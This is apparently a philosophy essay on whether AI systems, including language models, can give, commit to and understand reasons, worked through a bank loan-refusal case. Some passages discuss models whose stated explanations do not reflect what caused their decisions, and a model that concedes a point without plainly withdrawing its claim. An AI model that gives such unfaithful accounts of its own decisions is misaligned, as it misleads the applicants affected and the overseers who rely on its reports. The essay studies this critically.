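Zerilli limits his argument to networks that learn from labelled examples, and Herbert's system only ranks applicants. A language model can also answer questions about its verdict, which a classifier cannot do. If the engineer asks why an unstable income matters, the model may answer that missed payments cost the lender money that it could have lent to others.

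On the interpretative view, however, the answers have to be accurate about the decision-maker. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that models' explanations of their outputs are not really explanations, because they do not reflect the process that produced those outputs. Later evidence suggests that this claim is too broad. Models disclose planted hints at very different rates, and in some tasks changing a written step usually changes the answer to the one the new step implies. But a model could accurately identify the facts that caused its refusal and still explain why they matter by repeating what lenders typically say.

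The engineer could test this by leaving the applicant's file alone and adding to the model's instructions that a charity will cover all losses and that the bank now wants to help people with irregular work. If the model had been refusing because of the repayment risk, an unstable income should stop counting against the applicant and might begin to count in his favour. If the refusals continue, the lender's costs probably weren't why the model refused, even though it cited them. As with edits to a rationale, she would also have to check that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning makes little difference.

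A concern that comes from an instruction could still explain a model's decisions, even if one objects that the concern is not the model's own. Many loan officers care about repayment only because it is their job, and we still explain their decisions by that concern. A language model that passed the test would meet much of what the interpretative view requires, so this half of Graff's dilemma is weaker against language models than against classifiers. The other half still largely applies, because a model can state that a consideration favours refusal without taking it to favour refusal.

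### Justifying a decision without explaining it

The applicant may not need the network's motivating reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions are owed a justification, which requires only normative reasons. They compare this with an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, was really moved by sympathy for the police.

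Babic and colleagues criticise LIME, a popular explanation method that both Zerilli and Baum's group cite with approval. When a complex model refuses someone a loan, LIME builds a simple linear model that gives the same result for that person, and reports how much weight the simple model gives to income, debts and so on. A straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere, so another applicant would get different weights. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. It is presented as a motivating reason but is not one, and it is not a good normative reason either, because the fitting procedure does not reliably track moral considerations. They add that nothing like the beliefs and desires of Dennett's intentional stance can emerge from such a mechanical procedure. The simplification would not trouble Zerilli, who requires only that the explanation predict what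 the network does.

Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, who is 57th in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, someone would have to compare his need, his chance of surviving the operation and his expected years of healthy life with those of other patients, and confirm that his race played no part. Suppose the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. However well we understand the algorithm, it is hard to see what could justify Tom's place, except perhaps a fair lottery. Understanding can even reduce trust, as it would if a perfectly transparent algorithm slightly lowered the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car.

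The proposal has an awkward consequence for the loan case. The postcode network refused an applicant whose income really was unstable. A human reviewer could cite the income as a normative reason and perhaps justify the refusal, although the same applicant would have got the loan at another address. Babic and colleagues can answer that we should also assess the process and the pattern of outcomes across many applicants. But to know whether a pattern is justified, we again need an explanation of what produced it. In one of their examples, doctors treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients are refused treatment four times as often as white patients. That may be acceptable if the white patients are sicker, but not if the doctors' tests miss illness in Black patients. The appeal court makes a similar exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

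Babic and colleagues also think people should do the justifying. They argue that data about what most people approve of can't settle what is right, so the moral reasoning should not be left to a machine. A language model could still draft an argument for people to assess, just as a colleague can assess the loan officer's argument without knowing why she refused the loan. But if only people judge whether the argument is good, the decision may be justified without the network having justified it.

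### Measuring what a neuron speaks for

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) apply the word "reason" to what happens inside a network. They use a mathematical theory by Leitgeb in which reasons for belief add up like forces. For example, black clouds are a reason to expect rain, a forecast of rain is another, and together they make a stronger one. Each reason is a vector, or list of numbers, with one number for each possible situation that measures how strongly the reason supports it.

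Researchers compute the *reasons vector* of a neuron, one of a network's units, by running the network on a sample of inputs and recording the neuron's activation for each one. Suppose there are only four kinds of loan file. The reasons vectors of these two invented neurons are their activations on each kind.

| Income | Postcode | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstable | in the district | 2 | 1 |
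| unstable | elsewhere | 1 | −1 |
| steady | in the district | 0 | 1 |
| steady | elsewhere | −1 | −1 |

A proposition, such as "the income is unstable", corresponds to the set $A$ of situations in which it is true. Let $b$ assign a starting probability to each situation $w_k$, and let $x_k$ be the neuron's activation there. Updating on the neuron gives $A$ the new probability

$$b * x(A) = \frac{\sum_{w_k \in A} e^{x_k}\, b(w_k)}{\sum_{k} e^{x_k}\, b(w_k)}.$$

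The strength with which the neuron speaks for $A$ is half the logarithm of the factor by which this update multiplies the odds of $A$:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{b * x(A) \,/\, b * x(\text{not } A)}{b(A) \,/\, b(\text{not } A)}.$$

If the four kinds of file are equally common, the odds that the income is unstable start at 1. The first neuron multiplies them by

$$\frac{e^2 + e^1}{e^0 + e^{-1}} = e^2 \approx 7.4,$$

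so its strength for "the income is unstable" is 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "the postcode is in the district". One neuron can therefore speak for several propositions, which is useful because neurons often take part in more than one concept. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors.

The second neuron responds only to the postcode. It speaks for "the postcode is in the district" with strength 1 and for "the income is unstable" with strength 0. But suppose that half of all files come from the district, and that three quarters of applicants there have unstable incomes, compared with one quarter elsewhere. The neuron's strength for "the income is unstable" then rises to about 0.4, although its activations have not changed. So a positive strength does not show that a neuron detects what it speaks for. To separate income from postcode, an engineer would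 need a sample in which the two vary independently.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method by intervening on networks. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and computed reasons vectors from 1,024 test images. For images of each digit, they altered the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. This always changed the network's answer, except for the digit 1. It was harder to make the network give a chosen wrong digit as its answer. Altering the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the chosen digit worked about 60% of the time for most digits. In a network additionally trained to have stronger reasons, this worked 60–80% of the time for every digit. That network was also more accurate on images altered to fool it. At one level of distortion it was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for an otherwise similar network.

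They also studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, as it judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. For excerpts that the model had correctly judged positive, they changed the five internal values that counted most strongly toward a positive verdict and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their averages. The verdict became negative in 97.9% of cases. A similar intervention turned 98.6% of correct negative verdicts positive.

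These are good results for a method that requires no extra training, but the interventions were drastic. The researchers replaced each of the five positive values $a$ with $m - 5a$, where $m$ was that value's average, so a value of 2 with an average of 0.5 would become −9.5. The experiment shows that these values can control the verdict, but not how much they contribute to it without intervention.

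The method captures reasons in an evidential sense. Hornischer and Leitgeb say they are concerned with epistemic reasons, which are reasons for belief, and their formula describes how an agent with starting probabilities $b$ should revise them. In the experiments, the researchers supplied those probabilities by treating all sampled inputs as equally likely. A barometer's needle also gives whoever reads it a reason to expect rain, though the barometer has no reasons. The interventions show that later parts of the network respond to the neuron, whereas nothing in the barometer responds to the needle. But they don't show that the network regards the activation as favouring anything, which is the attitude Graff found missing.

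A reasons vector also describes what a neuron speaks for across a whole sample, so it doesn't by itself explain why the network refused this applicant. A neuron that speaks strongly for "the income is unstable" is evidence about the income, but whether an unstable income favours refusing the loan depends on the lender's aims, which the formula doesn't include.

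## Whether a network can stand behind its reasons

If a loan officer tells an applicant that she is refusing him because his income is unstable, and he disputes the claim, she must defend it or take it back. If she takes it back, she can no longer refuse him on that ground. Some philosophers think that giving a reason requires accepting obligations like these. If they are right, a network might not be giving a reason even when its refusals depend on income just as they should, because it might not be committed to anything it writes.

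### Giving reasons as a social practice

Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that when we call someone's state of mind knowledge, we are placing it in the *space of reasons*, where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as a psychologist might describe a mood. So when we say the officer knows the applicant's income is unstable, we treat her as able to justify that claim.

Robert Brandom developed this idea into a theory of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, someone who asserts a claim undertakes a *commitment* to it, and so takes on a responsibility to give reasons for it if asked. She also presents herself as having *entitlement* to the claim, meaning the right to make it, and lets others rely on it. If a colleague refuses the same applicant a credit card because the officer said his income was unstable, the colleague can refer anyone who objects to the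 officer.

Brandom compares conversation to a game in which each participant keeps score of what the others are committed and entitled to. Speakers can be committed to more than they realise. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad gives the example of someone who insists he said only that an app helps with loneliness. Depending on what else he has said, he may still be committed to playing down its risks.

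Some consequences of a claim are actions. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, repeat Brandom's example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't know that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run, so on Brandom's view the child can't really mean it.

### A challenge and a withdrawal

Suppose the officer tells an applicant, "We refused because your income is unstable." He asks how she knows. "You earned almost nothing in two months out of every three," she says. He shows her his contract and replies, "My employer pays me quarterly, and every payment for three years has been the same."

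| Stage | What the officer is committed to | Her entitlement to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| She says his income is unstable | the claim, and defending it if asked | stands until someone challenges it |
| He asks how she knows | the same | depends on her answer |
| She cites his monthly earnings | the claim and her evidence for it | restored |
| He shows her the contract, and she accepts it | the same, plus a fact that undermines the claim | lost, unless she has other evidence |
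| She withdraws the claim | the monthly figures and the contract | no longer needed |

She could have defended the claim at the fourth stage, perhaps by pointing out that the contract ends in March. Once she withdraws it, she no longer has her stated reason for the refusal, so she has to find another or reconsider. Her colleague can no longer rely on her word about the credit card. If a later applicant is also paid quarterly, she can't cite the same pattern against him without explaining what is different.

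When a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of his income, she also claims that his income made the difference. If his neighbourhood swayed her, that claim could be wrong even if she can defend everything she says about his earnings. The applicant could challenge it by finding someone with the same earnings and a better address who got a loan. An unfaithful explanation is therefore also a claim that she would no longer be entitled to make if he had such evidence.

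### Whether present systems take part

In 2021 Heinrichs and Knell, whose work Sparrow and Flenady describe as an important exception to the neglect of this question, used Brandom's account to deny that AI systems were in the space of reasons. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. To claim to know something is to undertake a commitment to it and to justifying it on request.
2. Undertaking a commitment requires a normative attitude, which involves understanding oneself as bound by norms in relation to others.
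3. Present deep-learning systems seem unable to adopt this attitude.
4. So these systems do not really make knowledge claims, and we should regard them as sophisticated tools.

Heinrichs and Knell's examples included a program that recommends books and a network that classifies skin lesions. We use the outputs of such systems as premises, just as we take a dog's bark as a reason to lock the door, but nobody seriously asks the dog to account for a false alarm. Heinrichs and Knell thought networks seem like speakers because they are so complex and find patterns that people can't. They did not rule out that future systems might undertake commitments, but admitted that nobody knows exactly which capacities this would require.

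One of their complaints was that we can discuss a book with a bookseller but not with a recommendation system. A language model can discuss the book, which removes the most obvious difference between the bookseller and the system. But this does not refute the third premise, since a system might answer questions without understanding itself as bound by anything.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues against recent accounts of this kind. He holds that a system can be a rational agent no matter how complex its underlying deep network is, and that any system able to play Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons belongs in the space of reasons. The first point is sound, since human brains are complex too. Heinrichs and Knell could accept the second, because they think that playing the game requires the normative attitude. The dispute is about whether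 making, defending and withdrawing claims appropriately is enough to count as playing.

Brandom himself has regarded the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, as quite an appropriate test. Heinrichs and Knell object that much conversation consists of pleasantries that nobody expects anyone to justify. A stricter examiner could skip the pleasantries and only challenge the machine's claims.

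### From responsibility to assertion

Sparrow and Flenady reach a more sweeping conclusion:

1. Asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.
4. So a machine's statements, by themselves, give nobody a reason to believe or do anything. They can serve as justifications only if a person accepts responsibility for them.

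They call this problem the *testimony gap*. For the second premise they rely mainly on wide agreement among writers on the ethics of AI. Their own explanation of why machines are not moral agents is that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse, which we recognise in faces and bodies. We would not know what it meant to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They acknowledge that this explanation is controversial but say their argument works with any other.

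The step from responsibility to assertion is weaker than it looks, because "responsible" can mean two things. In Brandom's account of assertion, it means having to defend a claim or withdraw it, while in the second premise it means being open to blame and punishment. The argument is valid only if nobody can have the first kind of responsibility without the second. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two kinds by pointing out that we criticise people for bad claims, that people feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, and that professionals face punishment for serious errors of judgement.

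A lack of full moral responsibility does not by itself show that a machine can't assert. When a five-year-old says that the biscuits are finished, her father can ask how she knows, she can show him the empty tin, and she can take the claim back if he finds another packet. Few people would call her a full moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady could plausibly reply that adults treat her as a speaker because she is on the way to becoming one, but this concedes that a speaker can start to answer for claims before being fully responsible for actions.

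Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues in the opposite direction. He claims that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and that language models are not morally responsible because they can't. Combining the two arguments would be circular, since each uses the other's conclusion as a premise. As independent support, Keshet says that models only learn statistical patterns of text and sample from probabilities, that their outputs have meaning only for the people who interpret them, and that a model does not take its outputs as its own. The appeal to training and sampling comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warned against, since a description of how a system produces words doesn't settle what else it does. The point about ownership is more serious, and it needs evidence about how models treat what they have already said.

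The fourth step also needs qualifying. Brandom discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. He allows that we can infer the presence of something red from the squawk, as we could from a photocell, because the two reliably go together. A reliable machine can likewise provide evidence. But the parrot isn't a speaker who has made a claim and to whom we can refer doubters. We don't always need such a speaker, though. Anyone can check a proof that the square of an even number is even without knowing who wrote it, and the officer can check a model's claim about earnings against the file.

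### Reasons that change later conduct

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Uwe Peters argues that people who state a reason tend to bring their later thoughts and actions into line with it. He is answering the claim that human decisions are as opaque as a network's because people make up their reasons too. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, participants who had explained why they chose a face they hadn't actually chosen went on to choose that face when asked again. In another experiment, researchers misled people about which side of a political issue they had supported. Many did not notice and defended the wrong side, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

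A person's explanation can begin as a confabulation and become more accurate, because people tend to act on the reasons they give. Peters contrasts this with programs such as LIME, which explain another system's decisions without affecting them. Suppose a network predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation program attributes the prediction to age because age and ethnicity are correlated. The explanation will remain wrong until a programmer corrects it, while a person who had cited age would tend to start using it. Peters warns that people may trust a machine's explanation because they assume that whoever gives a reason will try to live up to it.

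This difference is real, but it does less than it might seem to make people transparent. A loan officer who falsely cites income as the reason for a decision may start giving income more weight without giving the postcode any less. Peters allows that the new commitment may combine with the original cause instead of replacing it. He also takes the fact that people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency as evidence that they mostly live up to their stated reasons. But people can only make that accusation if they can compare decisions, and loan applicants seldom see each other's files.

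The contrast with people is clearest when one program makes a decision and another explains it. A language model can do both, and what it writes stays in its input for the rest of the conversation. The reason it gives for refusing one request can therefore influence its next decision.

### Memory, consistency and withdrawal

When a new conversation starts, the network no longer has the reason it gave earlier unless the program supplies it again. The bank's engineer could store each refusal with the reason given and show the network the relevant records when it assesses a new file. The network would then be somewhat like a common-law judge, Brandom's favourite model of how norms develop. A judge decides a case in the light of earlier ones and has to justify any departure from them, and a later judge may overturn the decision.

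A model might ignore a stored reason, so storing one doesn't commit the model to it. To test for commitment, the engineer could store a loan refusal based on irregular earnings, then give the model a second applicant with the same earnings and a better postcode. A committed decision-maker would refuse again, point to a difference that matters for repayment, or admit that the first refusal was wrong. A model that simply grants the second loan isn't committed to its stored reason.

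Consistency is not enough either. A spreadsheet that refuses everyone with irregular earnings is perfectly consistent, but it can't respond when an applicant shows that he is paid quarterly. Language models can be even less consistent than the spreadsheet, because programs often choose the model's tokens at random according to their probabilities. The same application might then lead to a refusal on one run and a loan on the next.

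Willingness to withdraw can also be a fault. A model that gives up its reason whenever an applicant complains is as unresponsive to reasons as one that never gives it up. Let $w_{\text{good}}$ be the probability that the model withdraws a reason after a challenge that defeats it, and $w_{\text{bad}}$ the probability that it withdraws after a baseless one. A better measure than either is

$$R = w_{\text{good}} - w_{\text{bad}}.$$

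A compliant model with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.05, and so does a stubborn one with 0.10 and 0.05. A model with 0.90 and 0.10 scores 0.80, which would be good evidence that it distinguishes the two kinds of challenge.

Muhammad tried challenges of this kind in one conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that such companions can provide "genuine comfort" but carry risks, and that regulation would be better than a ban. When he told it to reconsider using harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting", it called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, comparing the case to social media and dating apps. He then told it to assume that long-term studies had found the companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. It acknowledged the conflict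 with its earlier answer and said a ban would become easier to defend, but it never plainly took back the claim about comfort.

Muhammad concludes that the model described how someone should revise a view without clearly revising its own. This seems a little harsh, since the studies in his test were hypothetical and a careful person might also say only what would follow if they were real. One conversation can illustrate this kind of evasion but can't show how common it is.

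Other experiments measure how well models can report on themselves. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews several. In some, models trained to have a particular tendency could describe it when asked. In another, a researcher inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations and checked whether its reports about its internal state reflected them. The reports sometimes did, but not reliably. Accurate self-reports would help a model keep to its reasons, but they are not commitments, since someone can accurately report that she always underestimates risky borrowers and have no intention of changing.

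### A test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to identify commitments without first finding beliefs or intentions inside a system. Let $C$ be the constraints on the system, such as limited memory or time, and let $S(C)$ be the strategies open to any system with those constraints. If $U(s)$ measures how well strategy $s$ achieves a given goal in a given environment, the best available strategy is

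$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S(C)} U(s).$$

Researchers then change the constraints, such as by giving the system less time or misleading information. If it switches to the best strategy still available, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a *meta-reflective capacity* for that goal. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment. A system that gives up at the first difficulty has at most a flimsy aspiration, since we expect a committed person to keep finding the best way to pursue a goal.

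Such commitments come in degrees. Suppose one vegan eats meat when she is starving or when refusing would be rude, and another only when she is starving. The second is more committed, because she fails under only some of the conditions under which the first does. This test does not rank the second against a third who eats meat only to be polite. Someone who thinks that veganism permits meat in an emergency has not failed when she eats it while starving. We could distinguish her from someone who thinks it wrong but gives in, because more willpower would change only the latter's behaviour.

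Fleig-Goldstein also distinguishes between kinds of failure. A driver may miss a speed limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously, which is excusable. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence. He suggests that these cases differ mainly in how far people can reasonably overcome the cause of the failure. We would have to make new distinctions for AI systems, whose limitations are often unlike ours.

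Fleig-Goldstein gives an old example of the capacity in language models. When told that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree and apologise, while the later GPT-4 stood by its answer of 6. He takes this as a sign that GPT-4 had a limited but genuine commitment to norms of rationality. By contrast, some image generators that were asked for a room with no elephant drew an elephant, apologised, and drew another. He considers repeated failure to correct an error much stronger evidence against a commitment than the error itself.

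He accepts that a toaster would be weakly committed to making toast if it fetched bread when it had none and ordered more when the bread box was empty. But this kind of commitment is persistence towards a goal. In Brandom's account, someone has to defend a commitment or give it up when challenged, and nobody could ask the toaster to justify making toast.

The test could still be useful to the bank. Suppose the engineer deletes the postcode from every file and the model starts inferring each applicant's district from the name of their school. By Fleig-Goldstein's standard, this would be evidence that the model is committed to excluding the district, whatever it writes about income. To apply the standard strictly, the engineer would need to know the best strategy available to the model under each set of constraints, which is rarely possible for a task as open-ended as lending.

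### What designers can build and others must grant

Even a model that passed every test might not have the standing of a speaker. Brandom observes that people can't make themselves good chess players by regarding themselves as good, because the players whose judgement they respect have to recognise them as good. The table separates what a bank's engineers could build from what other people would have to accept.

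| Part of the practice | What designers could build | What others would have to grant |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | replies that address the objection | a right to put objections to the model |
| Withdrawal | giving up a reason after a good objection but not a bad one | the authority to reverse a refusal |
| Continuity | stored reasons that shape later decisions | agreement on whether an updated model inherits them |
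| Reliance | accurate claims, with suitable confidence | permission to cite the model's word as a justification |

Fenoglio argues that normative standing is a position in a practice, so no test of an isolated system could detect it. He holds that only people currently enforce the standards and bear the responsibility, and that a more capable model would not change this. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

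Capability alone does not give a model the standing of a speaker, but a community also needs grounds for granting that standing. Chess players would be making a mistake if they accepted a player who could not move the pieces, and so would a bank that declared its thermometer answerable for the room temperature. Tests of whether a model can remember and withdraw its claims can show whether granting it standing would be sensible, though they can't settle whether it has that standing. Granting it too early would also be convenient for the bank, because staff could refer every complaint to a system with no power to change anything.

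For now, the people who build and use the system have to answer for it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defines *answerability* as being open to a reasonable demand for the reasons that justify one's conduct. He argues that someone can be answerable without being at fault. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck still owes the parents an account of what happened. On Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, which may apply to many people involved in developing and using one AI system. (Other philosophers think that answerability requires the harm to reflect the person's judgement, so they would excuse the driver.)

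But an applicant who asks why they were refused needs more than an assurance that everyone took care. Sparrow and Flenady think a person can *vouch* for a machine by taking responsibility for its claims. "The machine said so" might excuse her if a claim is wrong, but it does not justify the claim. They accept that a good record, observed by someone with sound judgement, may be enough, so she need not understand how the machine works. The officer who sends the model's refusal letter would be vouching for two claims, that the applicant's income is unstable and that this is why the model refused. She can check the first by reading the file. For the second, she needs evidence like the engineer's reruns, because a model's record of predicting defaults doesn't show whether the postcode decided this case.

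## What it would be for a model to understand its own output

Someone who asks whether a model understands a loan refusal letter it wrote might be asking whether it understands what the sentences mean, understands why they are true, or knows why it produced them. The loan officer who signs the letter knows what "unstable income" means, why it worries a lender and, within limits, why she signed.

A person can know what a sentence means, why it is true, or why they said it, without knowing the other two. An actor who has never studied physics may learn the German line "Eis schwimmt auf Wasser" ("Ice floats on water") by its sound. He knows that he says it because it is in his script. A physicist who speaks no German may have the same line stuck in her head from a song. She understands why ice floats, but she doesn't know that the line is about ice or why it came to her. A German who says it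 because of a hypnotist's suggestion he has forgotten knows what it means, but may not know why ice floats or why he said it.

### What the words mean

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that running a program can't produce understanding. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to work out which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. One story might be about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and the question might be whether he ate it. Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story mentions a hamburger.

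The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If the right program is enough for understanding, then there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So the right program is not enough for understanding.

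The argument applies to language models too, because a person could in principle do their arithmetic by hand. GPT-J, the six-billion-weight model that Zelikman and colleagues trained, needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 190 years to produce one token. Some critics think we shouldn't trust our intuitions about cases this strange.

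A more common objection, the *systems reply*, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese although he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

David Cole and Ned Block replied that this would put two minds in one head. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be Searle's, and won't draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the conversation, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance doesn't show that nobody understands. This is a good objection to Searle's proof, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything. Searle was right that fluent answers can't settle that, because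 the dispute is over whether fluent answers are enough.

Other critics concede that the room understands nothing and propose to change it. On the *robot reply*, a computer with cameras and arms could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only deliver more symbols to the man in the room. On the *brain simulator reply*, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. But a similar intuition would be mistaken about real brains. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious, and argued that they would find it just as implausible that squirting chemicals at each other amounted to understanding English.

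Searle thought that brains understand because of their biological causal powers, and that other materials might or might not have such powers. He didn't identify these powers, so we can't use his view to check whether a particular machine understands. We might be able to check with a theory of what gives words their meaning.

According to *conceptual-role semantics*, a concept's meaning comes from its place in a network of inferences. On this view, part of what "income" means is that someone who loses a job usually loses income, and that people repay loans out of it. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that language models learn such roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, so a model's lack of contact with things needn't prevent it from grasping meanings.

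One difficulty with this view is that if every inference contributes to meaning, then a model that learns that quarterly pay can be stable has changed what it means by "income", and perhaps by every other word. Roles also seem unable to determine what words refer to. In a mirror image of our world, people could write exactly the same books, and "left" would have the same role in them but refer to what we call right. Block's version of the theory avoids some of these problems by including links to perception and action, but a model that only reads and writes text neither perceives nor acts in any straightforward sense. It's also unclear whether statistical relations between words amount to inferential roles or only imitate them.

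Theories that explain reference by causal history handle the mirror case better. On these theories, a model's "left" refers to our left because its training text came from us, just as people can refer to Aristotle through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Some philosophers object that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do, and that models may have no intentions. Even if models don't need intentions, a causal history only gives their words meaning. They may still not understand those words, just as the actor doesn't understand the German words he speaks.

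Evidence from inside networks bears more directly on understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the transformer's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Reading information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to reading a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might be able to do it, but the pond doesn't understand the word. But researchers also changed the Othello network's internal representation of a square, and the network then chose moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its training on text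 had given it something that worked like a picture of the board. Later research suggests that this picture is a patchwork of local rules rather than a single coherent model of the game.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models can have *conceptual understanding*, meaning that they connect the many ways a thing can appear. Their main example is a *feature*, or direction in a model's activations, that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

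That reply is false, which matters because it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. If a state were merely an effect of bridges on the network, it would be neither correct nor incorrect. Beckmann and Queloz cite the view that a state has the function of representing something if training selected it for doing so, and that it misrepresents when it occurs in response to something else.

The bank's engineer could look for a feature for unstable income in the same way. The feature should respond to a zero-hours contract and to a seasonal fishing job, but only weakly to a large and steady salary. If she increased its activation while the model read about a civil servant, the model should treat him as someone with an unstable income. A model that passed these tests would have much of what we expect from someone who knows what "unstable income" means. This wouldn't satisfy Searle, who thought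 that any such structure could exist in a system of water pipes that understood nothing.

### Why it is true

Someone can know what "An unstable income is a reason to refuse a loan" means, and know from a banker that it is true, without understanding why it is true. Alison Hills argues in "Understanding Why" (2016) that understanding why something is true requires a set of abilities as well as correct beliefs about it and its explanation. The table groups these abilities and adds a test of each for the bank's model.

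| Ability | A test |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | answer questions about the steps of a lender's argument |
| Explain in one's own words | explain the point to an applicant without the stock phrases |
| Get from the reason to the conclusion, and back | expect missed payments from irregular earnings, and suggest irregular earnings as a possible explanation of missed payments |
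| Do the same in similar cases | work out what follows for a farmer who is paid once a year and has large savings |

The last ability separates understanding from memorisation. A trainee who has memorised the banker's explanation can repeat it but won't know what to do about the farmer.

Tests of people rarely have to cover every ability, because anyone who can explain a point well can usually apply it. In language models, one ability has been a less reliable sign of another. In 2023 Peter West, Yejin Choi and colleagues proposed the *generative AI paradox*. People normally find it harder to produce expert work than to understand it. The models of the time could often write text or make images as well as people or better, but were worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list or answering questions about what they had just produced.

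Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this undermines exams. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that sorts possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of human interpretations, an examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions $S$, called a *keystone*, such that

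$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*.$$

The inference fails for a system whose interpretation lies outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. Such a system can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

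To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
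| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Edit something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The rate for the first task is twice the proportion of wrong answers, so guessing gives a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 means the models were wrong about 28% of the time, which is still a lot for systems that had just given the right definition. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, had the lowest rate on this task but tied for the highest on editing.

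The researchers also tested whether the models were mistaken but consistent, or inconsistent. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate query, classify what it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, meaning they often disagreed with themselves, while DeepSeek-R1 (0.04) and o3-mini (0.03) rarely did.

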